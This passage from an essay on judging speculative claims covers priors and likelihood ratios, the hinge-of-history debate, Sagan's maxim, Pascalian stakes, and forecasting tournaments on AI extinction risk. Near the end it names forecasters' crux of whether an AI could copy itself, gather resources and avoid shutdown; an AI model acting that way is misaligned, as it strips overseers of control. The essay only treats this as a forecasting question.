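Kokotajlo wants people to drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they are using. Some of his readers think this goes too far, because they find it useful to have one term for reasoning from general patterns and another for reasoning from how a thing works. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records that people use the pair for several different contrasts. Nobody in this dispute objects to the methods themselves, and Kokotajlo says he would use every one of them in some situations, including the anti-weirdness heuristic.

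Under the proposal, Cegłowski would have to call his point about the robes an anti-weirdness heuristic and his comparison with religion an analogy. Both may be worth something, but neither comes with a success rate like the one Fox could give from memory. To get one, Cegłowski would need to list past movements that expected a technology to transform the world and count how many were right.

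## Setting a starting probability and deciding who must argue

Someone who calls a scenario too wild to believe is often making a claim about its prior probability, the probability it had before anyone argued for it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky suggests a way to make that claim explicit. He guesses that "this is too wild" usually means there is some simple way of looking at the matter, perhaps oversimplified but still relevant, that makes the scenario look very unlikely. If a founder says that their startup will be the next Google, the simple view is that there may be millions of startups and hardly any become anything like Google. If someone says that college will be obsolete in ten years, the simple view is that college has lasted for hundreds of years.

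The founder can't do much with "that's absurd", but can answer "About one startup in a million gets that big, so what is different about yours?" The second critic has given a starting probability and asked for evidence, so we can work out how strong that evidence must be. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Two critics who call the brain-copy scenario absurd might start from very different probabilities. A critic who starts at 0.05 gives it odds of 1 to 19, while the speaker's 0.51 is roughly even odds. To bring that critic to 0.51, the speaker needs evidence about 20 times as likely to exist if the scenario is true as if it is false. For a critic who starts at 1 in 1,000, the ratio has to be about 1,000.

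### The most influential people ever

One case of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that we live during the "hinge of history", because our powers are growing fast and our descendants could spread through the galaxy if we survive the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) tests the more precise claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He measures influence by how much good people can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. An altruist who expects later people to be more influential therefore has a reason to save resources for them.

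For the prior, MacAskill uses the *self-sampling assumption*. Before looking at any evidence, you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million. He applies the same rule to influence:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, or 10 million centuries.
2. With a billion people per century, that makes 10^16 people.
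3. If our descendants settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, with as many people around each, the total is 10^24.
4. The chance of being among the million most influential is 10^6 ÷ 10^24, or 1 in 10^18.

This is about as likely as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. If only 100 trillion people are yet to be born, the chance rises to 1 in 100 million, which is more like winning a lottery.

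Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual 5% standard has a ratio of around 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments for the hinge of history are informal and mostly don't rest on data or well-understood mechanisms. He can't see why they should count for more than the trial, let alone three million times as much.

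A tiny prior doesn't by itself rule out a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior of about 1 in 10^68, but if you deal the cards face up you should still believe what you see. But if they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim like this *fishy*, meaning that another reasonably plausible explanation would produce the same appearance. For the claim that we live at the hinge of history, the other explanation is that we are reasoning badly. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher of ancient China's Qin dynasty, who called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged his ruler to conquer his rivals.

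MacAskill put a number on this suspicion in an earlier version, the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). If one in a hundred centuries that aren't the hinge of history would still seem to be the hinge to people living in them (his candidates include the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars), then our own century's seeming to be the hinge has a likelihood ratio of at most 100. The rate of false alarms sets this limit, as it did for the listener who laughed at true scenarios.

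MacAskill does think our time is unusual, because everyone lives on one planet and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Even at 2% growth a year, in 10,000 years the economy would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. In 2019, given these considerations, he put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, a range he said felt made-up and unstable.

### A different prior

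In the comments on the 2019 post, Toby Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome MacAskill's prior, but he thought the prior was wrong. Extinction and a permanent "lock-in" of one set of values can each happen only once. If the chance of such an event is the same in every century until it happens, an early century is more likely to contain it than a late one, because it may already have happened before the late one begins.

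Nobody knows what that chance is, so Ord used a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something could have happened on n occasions and hasn't, the rule gives it a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2) on the next occasion. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next century is about 1 in 2,000. A variant that Ord prefers gives half that. But he also thinks we should count people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that count the coming century is roughly a twentieth of human history so far. This raises his prior to 5%, or 2.5% on the variant.

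| Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill) | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 2.5% (Ord's variant) | 7% | 72% |
| 5% (Ord, with Laplace's rule) | 14% | 84% |

Two people could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still end up at 1 in a million and 84%.

MacAskill replied that they were assigning priors to different claims. His was about being one of the most influential people, while Ord's was about a lock-in or an extinction happening soon, which might be out of anybody's control. He also showed that if people use Laplace's rule to estimate whether they are the most influential person ever, the probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose that only three people will ever live. The rule gives the first a 1/2 probability of being the most influential, the second 1/3 if the first wasn't, and the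 third 1/4 if neither of them was. The total is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4, but it should be 1 because one of the three has to be the most influential. MacAskill added that the rule's answer depends heavily on whether you start counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the first computers.

Ord said the exact formula mainly illustrated his broader point that the prior should fall over time. He also admitted that by Laplace's rule, counted in centuries, humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without such an event, which "reflects poorly on the prior". But he thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it seemed to make extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible even after looking at the evidence. MacAskill's later wording partly avoids this problem because it concerns only the claim that we are highly influential *and* have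 a vast future ahead, which leaves room for us to go extinct. It still implies that if there is a vast future, it almost certainly didn't depend on us.

One commenter used the name Steve to explain the disagreement. The first year in which anyone is called Steve probably comes fairly early in history, but the year with the most Steves could be much later. Laplace's rule is suited to estimating when something first happens, and MacAskill's to estimating when it peaks. The brain-copy scenario is about something happening for the first time, so a critic who asks "Of all the centuries to come, why this one?" is using the wrong kind of prior.

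Someone who can't choose between the priors could mix them. Giving 10% weight to Ord's 2.5% and the rest to MacAskill's 1 in 100 million produces a prior of 0.25%, which is 250,000 times MacAskill's. Another comment was that 2,000 centuries without a lock-in ought to reduce the weight on priors like Ord's, which made such a long wait improbable. Ord agreed that this might reduce or remove the effect. In a footnote to the published chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. That seems too quick, because his conclusion depends heavily on rejecting it.

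MacAskill also makes an argument that doesn't rely on the prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that piles of straw produced mice, and would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it on the distant future. People will presumably keep learning, so later generations should be more influential than we are. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both arguments and says MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways.

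### If every view is strange

Proponents can also reply that the critic's own view is just as strange. Karnofsky does this in a post that opens his series on whether this is the most important century. Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, starts from the claim he means to defend and compares it with the alternatives:

1. *His own view.* AI may set off an explosion in productivity by 2100, after which our descendants, or machines, could settle the galaxy for billions of years. We would then be living at the very start of the brief period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to populated. Karnofsky says this sounds crazy, and that its wildness was probably his biggest reason for doubting it for many years.
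2. *The "conservative" view.* All this will happen, but in 500 years, or even in 100,000. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, the difference between 2100 and the year 100,000 is less than a pixel wide. We would still be among a tiny proportion of people living at an extraordinary time.
3. *The "sceptical" view.* It will never happen. Perhaps settling other stars is too hard, nobody will want to, we will go extinct first, or aliens will stop us. Karnofsky gives these possibilities more than 50% between them. But he thinks it would take wild confidence about the limits of technology, or about what people will choose in the long run, to call them overwhelmingly likely.
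4. *Why no view is tame.* Settling the galaxy seems feasible, and yet the galaxy looks empty. If other species already filled it, or if space travel looked hopeless, we could hold an ordinary view of our place in history. Karnofsky thinks the likeliest explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. Signs of it elsewhere would move him a long way from his view, because whatever had stopped other species would probably stop us too.

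This is a good reply to anyone who rejects Karnofsky's view *only* because it would make us special, since the conservative view makes us special too. It doesn't show that anything will happen by 2100. Suppose there is a 40% chance that our descendants settle the galaxy within 100,000 years. If settlement is equally likely to start in each of those 1,000 centuries, the chance that it starts in this one is 0.04%.

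In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky separates the claim that a galactic civilisation will come eventually from the claim that it could come soon, and argues for the second separately, based on accelerating economic growth. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he works out a prior of about 1 in 1,000 for this century, compared with the 15–30% he wants to defend, and says that a burden of proof remains. To get from that prior to that range, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of between about 180 and 430. Part of that evidence is that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history.

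Karnofsky's treatment of the sceptical view is less convincing. He calls it wild to be nearly certain that the galaxy will never be settled, but few sceptics need to be that sure. Putting the chance that it won't happen at 80% isn't extravagant, and Karnofsky himself puts that chance above 50%.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument about minds in *The Weirdness of the World* (2024). He defends *universal bizarreness*, the thesis that every well-developed theory of consciousness and its place in the world conflicts sharply with common sense somewhere. Materialists think a mind is just matter arranged in the right way. Schwitzgebel has argued that if they are right, the United States is probably conscious, since its citizens exchange huge amounts of information and it responds to its surroundings as a complex whole. People who believe in immaterial souls have to say which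 animals have one and how a soul moves a body. Idealists have to say that the material world is somehow made of minds or depends on them. Schwitzgebel thinks common sense about the mind contradicts itself, so any consistent theory has to give part of it up.

This bears on premise 1 of the brain-copy argument, that a mind depends only on brain structure that people could copy. Suppose a critic gives the premise a probability of 2% because thinking software would be bizarre, and gives the other 98% to something sensible turning out to be true. If Schwitzgebel is right, no sensible theory is available, and the critic has to divide that 98% among bizarre ones. If there are ten bizarre theories, including the premise, and no reason to prefer any of them, the premise rises to 10%. The speaker claimed 99%, and going from 10% to 99% requires evidence for this theory over the other nine.

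The same arithmetic applies to anyone who has met an incredulous stare, as Lewis did, and replies that the alternatives are incredible too. A critic may also fairly say that one strange view is much stranger than another. Schwitzgebel concludes that all these theories are doubtful, and he doesn't treat their shared strangeness as a reason to accept any of them.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

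Critics often say, without calculating a probability, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The idea goes back at least to David Hume's essay on miracles (1748). Hume wrote that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence, and that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who studied paranormal claims, asked for "extraordinary proof" in the 1970s. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the current wording famous in his television series *Cosmos* (1980), while discussing visits by aliens.

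In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen used the maxim against warnings that AI could kill everyone. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World" calls the position unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it, and complains that the main answer he hears is that nobody can prove it won't happen. He is right to reject that answer, because nobody can prove that demons won't kill everyone either. But "AI will not kill everyone" is also a forecast that nobody can test in advance, so his questions justify remaining unpersuaded by the warnings, but they don't justify confidence that the danger is unreal.

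Whether Sagan's maxim applies depends on what "extraordinary" means. Hume was thinking of events that break a law of nature. By that standard, faster-than-light neutrinos would be extraordinary but brain copies wouldn't. The maxim is a rule of probability only if an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Such evidence can look ordinary. A glance at the table is enough to establish one order of the cards out of 10^68, because you would hardly ever see that exact order if the cards were in another. People also call a claim extraordinary when it is merely unfamiliar or alarming. An alarming claim may deserve more checking, but being alarming doesn't make it less probable.

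Karnofsky (2021) accepts the maxim but denies that his claim about AI is as extraordinary as people think. He cites a report that estimated when AI would match human abilities using little more than how long people had been trying and how much they had invested. Its best guesses in 2021 were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate for a similar kind of AI by 2100 was about two-thirds. Moving from 20% to two-thirds requires a likelihood ratio of only 8, compared with the hundreds he needed when he started from a random century. The two ratios apply to different claims, since AI could match human abilities without this being the most important century. A critic who calls a claim extraordinary should therefore specify the claim and what it is being compared with.

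People who disagree about the prior itself can't use the maxim to settle who has to argue. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that someone who treats their own priors as the default, and demands that everyone else justify theirs, gives their own view an unfair advantage. In his view, whoever wants to change another person's mind has to offer that person an argument. This applies equally to a speaker who wants the audience to believe in brain copies and a critic who wants the speaker to stop believing in them, but not to a listener who only wants to remain unconvinced.

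### A small but sufficient probability

Proponents sometimes avoid the burden by claiming less. They admit that a scenario is unlikely, but say that even a 1% chance matters if the stakes are large enough. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises longtermism (the view that our effects on the very distant future matter most), calls this the *nontrivial probability gambit*. In his account, a critic says that a claim is implausible from the start and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it, and the proponent disputes neither point but still assigns the claim a 1% probability.

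His main example is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which longtermists use to argue that preventing extinction now is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad says that the versions behind the largest estimates combine several claims:

- The risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
- It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000.
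- It will then stay low for a million or a billion years, without exception.

If the risk stayed high, humanity would probably not last long enough for the distant future to contain many people. All four claims have to be true together, and Thorstad sees no reason to give the combination a probability anywhere near 1%. He compares the gambit to a game in which people take turns naming possibilities. Someone could propose a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The stakes would be enormous, but Thorstad would give this a probability below 10^-100. Countless specific stories can be told about the distant future, and most exclude one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities. He also thinks proponents use the gambit too often. If a conclusion depends on six doubtful claims, each with a 1% chance given the ones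 before it, the probability that all six are true is one in a trillion.

Chappell, whom Thorstad had quoted as an example, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1% as an illustration. His point was that a claim that is probably false can still determine what we should do if the stakes are high enough, so a critic has to show that its probability is negligible. Thorstad had written in a paper that the time of perils hypothesis was "probably false", and concluded that this may count against the importance of preventing extinction. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understand Chappell's point, and that he leaves them to choose their own probabilities.

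Another commenter thought the carols were a poor comparison because the story is far more specific than the time of perils, nobody has ever argued for it, and nobody would try to bring it about. People generally want to avoid dying in disasters, and they may keep working to make disasters rarer for as long as there are people. These are reasons to give the time of perils a higher probability, which is the kind of argument Thorstad had asked for.

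One of Thorstad's defenders gave an example of how a small probability can distort an estimate. Suppose you ask seven-year-olds for the exponent that describes how gravity weakens with distance. The right answer is −2, but some of them pick −20 or −200. If 60% choose the right answer and 20% choose each of the others, the average is about −45. Even if you give each wrong answer a weight of only 3.3%, the average is about −9, still far from −2. Because a small weight on an extreme option can dominate the result, you need a better reason for the weight than that someone named the option.

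Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't end the discussion, and Thorstad is right that 1% isn't a safe default. A critic who proposes 10^-20 also has to defend the number, because being wrong with that much confidence is a very large mistake. The choice of starting probability matters a great deal when somebody claims that the stakes are astronomical, but it hardly matters for the brain-copy scenario, because even the scornful critic gave that 5%.

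### When the stake swamps the smell test

Karnofsky distinguished two ways of making such a decision in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In *sequence thinking*, according to his definition as quoted in *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. The reasoning has the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X", like the speaker's argument about brain copies. In *cluster thinking*, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, some of them very crude, and weighs their conclusions against each other. According to *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, "This plan seems similar to other plans that have had bad results" is a perfectly good perspective, so a smell test can count as a perspective of its own.

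*Sequence thinking vs cluster thinking* reproduces his example of a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds of eventually colonising space. The following numbers are invented. A donor's gift would save 200 lives through the vaccines. Given to the research instead, it would have a one in a trillion chance of making possible a future with 10^30 lives. The average benefit of the research is 10^18 lives, which is 5 × 10^15 times as many as the vaccines would save.

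If the donor finds the space argument absurd and divides its probability by 19, the ratio for the better of the two listeners who judged scenarios by how absurd they seemed, the expected benefit of the research is still about 5 × 10^16 lives. Dividing by a million instead leaves 10^12 lives, five billion times the benefit of the vaccines. A large enough stake will outweigh any fixed discount, and the fundraiser can always raise the stake by describing a bigger future.

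A donor using cluster thinking limits how much any one perspective can contribute. Karnofsky says that an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another should get no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. One way to limit a perspective, shown in the table, is to give it one point for every factor of ten by which it favours a charity, so 10 times as good is 1 point and 100 times is 2.

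| Perspective | Favours | How many times as good | Points without a cap | Points with a cap of 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake multiplied by probability | Space research | 5 × 10^15 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Record of similar projects | Vaccines | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance to notice and fix mistakes | Vaccines | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Judgment of experienced donors | Vaccines | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a cap, the research beats the vaccines by 15.7 points to 2.2, and the other three perspectives have no effect on the result. With the cap, the vaccines win by 2.2 to 1.0. If the fundraiser raises the stake from 10^30 lives to 10^40, the research gains ten points without the cap and none with it.

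One argument against a cap is that stakes sometimes really are that different. If both arguments reached the cap, a danger to everyone alive would count no more than a danger to one town. The level of the cap is also arbitrary. In this example, the donor would still choose the vaccines with a cap of 100 times but would choose the research with a cap of 1,000 times, and the method provides no basis for choosing between the caps. The result also depends on how the donor counts perspectives. A fundraiser could split the space argument into three that sound different and get three votes, and a critic could do the same with three versions of "this sounds absurd".

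Karnofsky himself lists advantages of sequence thinking. It makes a person's assumptions visible, so others can find the weak one. With cluster thinking, it may be hard to say what would change the result. He also observes that people who rely on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable beliefs and improve much less with study. This suggests using sequence thinking to investigate a scenario and cluster thinking to decide what to do about it in the meantime.

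The donor could also resist an enormous stake by ignoring probabilities below a threshold, as some philosophers and mathematicians do, but their thresholds differ widely. Émile Borel suggested one in a million, which would exclude the space research, while the philosopher Bradley Monton's 5 × 10^-16 would allow it.

A better defence is to let the probability fall as the stake rises, as MacAskill's prior does. In a future with 10^30 people, hardly anyone can be the person whose gift decides whether all the others live. Suppose the donor starts by giving their own gift a 1 in 10^30 chance of deciding this. The research is then worth one life on average before the donor hears any argument for it, and it becomes the better choice only if the argument has a likelihood ratio of more than 200. Raising the stake to 10^40 lives doesn't help the fundraiser, because the prior falls to 1 in 10^40. Chappell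 says he takes this approach to strangers who promise astronomical rewards for money, although he finds the case for preventing extinction much more credible. But a donor who applies it to space research has to answer Ord, who would say that people living this early in history may have that much influence.

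## What happened when sceptics and proponents examined the premises together

Most of the critics and proponents discussed so far argued at a distance, in books, talks and blog posts. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has twice asked people who disagree about dangers to humanity to work through their reasons together, and both times recorded little change in their probability estimates.

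### The 2022 tournament

The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on a particular danger, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

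Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report the main results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. The experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. Their estimates were proportionally closer for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, at 20% and 9% respectively.

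After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically updating their probabilities on the evidence, but less so if they had been looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and doing so more freely about dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

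The first of those patterns may be innocent, because someone who expects a danger to build slowly will honestly give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The distant date also protects both groups from embarrassment, since the superforecasters' forecasts for 2100 can't be proved wrong any sooner than the experts' can.

Scott Alexander suggested a simpler reason. Many participants might never have encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, might not have been long enough to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes his suggestion and then tests it.

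### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. This time there was one main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

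The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts. The institute found them through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

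| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, asked at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, asked at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

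A piece of evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 210 to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%. Persuasion seems to explain little of even the small shift in the first two rows. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The results count against Alexander's explanation. Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, but they still disagreed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself asks whether fewer people, meeting in person and for longer, would do better. The study also can't show how far experts in general disagree, because the organisers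 picked people from the two extremes.

### The premises that divided them

The two groups did not disagree about the premise that outsiders might have expected. Both gave roughly 90% to the arrival by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. (Some sceptics added that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would go on needing people.) Rosenberg and colleagues found that they disagreed about what comes next:

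- how long AI will take to become far better than humans at everything relevant
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Differences of a fairly ordinary size on these four points can produce the enormous gap in the conclusion. Suppose the catastrophe requires powerful AI and then four bad answers, and that each group gives every bad answer the same probability, assuming the earlier ones have already gone badly. To end up at 0.12%, the sceptics need 0.19 for each. The concerned group needs 0.69 to end up at 20%. On any single premise, then, one side would be saying "probably not" and the other "probably", but four such differences multiply to a factor of about 170. (The participants did not give these figures, and real ones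 would be less even.)

Much of the disagreement is about when the risk falls. The two groups' estimates were close, at 30% and 40%, when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a wider range of outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned participants put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Several sceptics objected to being thought complacent, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

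The thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from each. For example, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gave extremely bad outcomes about the same probability as the concerned group did, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. He also found the question about AI displacing humans hard to interpret, since it might cover a world in which people take the advice of machines that really represent their interests.

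### Looking for a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which were questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. The answers will usually be known by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate question by how much its answer was expected to change one person's forecast and how much it was expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

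They describe a fairly good crux for a concerned participant who starts with a 25% estimate of the catastrophe's probability and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to the crux question will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these estimates must average 25%, because anyone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. Such a question is 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and at least half of each group had a question at least that good.

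The most useful question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The expected narrowing is this small partly because the sceptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, but it would narrow the gap of 20-odd percentage points by less than one point. Most of the expected narrowing therefore has to come from the concerned group, who would be less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

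A small figure is also to be expected when people disagree this much. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a single question were likely to settle the matter, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The 5% is the effect of one question, and by 2030 the participants will have answers to many. The effects can't simply be added together, though, because if one alarming test result appears, others are more likely to appear too.

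The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about research into making AI do what its developers intend, though a long war between major powers also ranked high. The sceptics' best cruxes were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on most AI abilities and the economic effects of AI in the next few years were weak cruxes for both groups, although they are often debated.

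### Distrust of long arguments

The most important finding for judging speculative scenarios is that the concerned participants were willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are useful for forecasting at all.

In ASPIC+ terms, this objection undercuts every argument of a certain form. It isn't a smell test, because it doesn't depend on how strange the conclusion is and would apply just as well to a seven-step argument for something dull. It isn't a premise rebuttal either, because a proponent can answer every objection to every premise and still not persuade the sceptic.

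The formula for an unseen flaw shows why. Suppose a sceptic agrees that a catastrophe is 20% likely if the argument is reliable, but thinks arguments of this kind have only a 1 in 200 chance of being reliable, and otherwise puts the catastrophe at 0.02%. The overall estimate is then 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.0002 × 0.995 ≈ 0.12%, the median sceptic's figure. If the proponent strengthens the premises enough to raise the 20% to 80%, the overall estimate rises only to about 0.42%.

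Distrust alone is unlikely to explain the sceptics' 0.12% estimate. If they accepted everything else, by the same calculation they would have to give the argument less than a 0.6% chance of being sound to reach that figure, which would be extreme distrust. They more likely combined moderate distrust with doubts about particular premises.

The sceptics said a real-world demonstration of the dangerous abilities that the theory predicts would shift their views. Marc Andreessen also asked for something testable, but these sceptics helped to specify a test and said how far its result would shift their views.

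There is some reason to distrust long arguments, since small doubts accumulate and listeners are bad at noticing this. But the sceptics' position wasn't neutral either. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Each side was choosing a reference class, and the sceptics' choice also needs an argument to connect it with AI. Nobody knows whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't, and the institute lists this as a question for future research.

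An argument may leave someone unmoved because they started from a different prior or because they trust argument less, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. If the groups had differed only in their priors, they would probably have agreed about what to look for and ranked much the same cruxes first. They mostly didn't, which suggests that they also disagreed about what counts as evidence or had different dangers in mind.

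Social influence may also play a part. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that something important had come to light, although conformity could also explain the result. Relying on peers in this way, like Alexander's learned helplessness, works only if someone in the group still examines the evidence directly.

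Participants in collaborations of this kind often fail to convert their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether either side's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and about 41% said it was complicated. Some said the joint studies had revealed when each side's theory holds. The participants in the AI project could not run comparable studies on the year 2100.

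### Who was right about the near term

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

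| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because all four probably resulted from unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so it is safer to treat them as one or two surprises. If they were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favour.

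On climate technology, the experts overestimated progress more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was nearly twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

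These results only partly test anyone's view of 2100. The benchmark scores are evidence of how fast AI improves, which is part of the first of the four disagreements in the 2023 study. They provide little evidence about what goals an AI would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone or how society would respond. A sceptic could consistently accept that AI is improving faster than expected and still give those three premises the same low probabilities as before.

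Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence. If a 20% risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, the chance of the catastrophe arriving by 2030 would be about 2%. A concerned forecaster would then be 98% confident of seeing no catastrophe by 2030, and a sceptic nearly 100% confident, so seven years of survival would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of the long term, so accuracy doesn't help settle which long-term view is right. Perhaps skill at forecasting the next three years doesn't carry over to the next eighty, or perhaps 38 questions measure each person's skill too roughly to reveal a connection. Many more questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence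 exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Breaking public statements into premises

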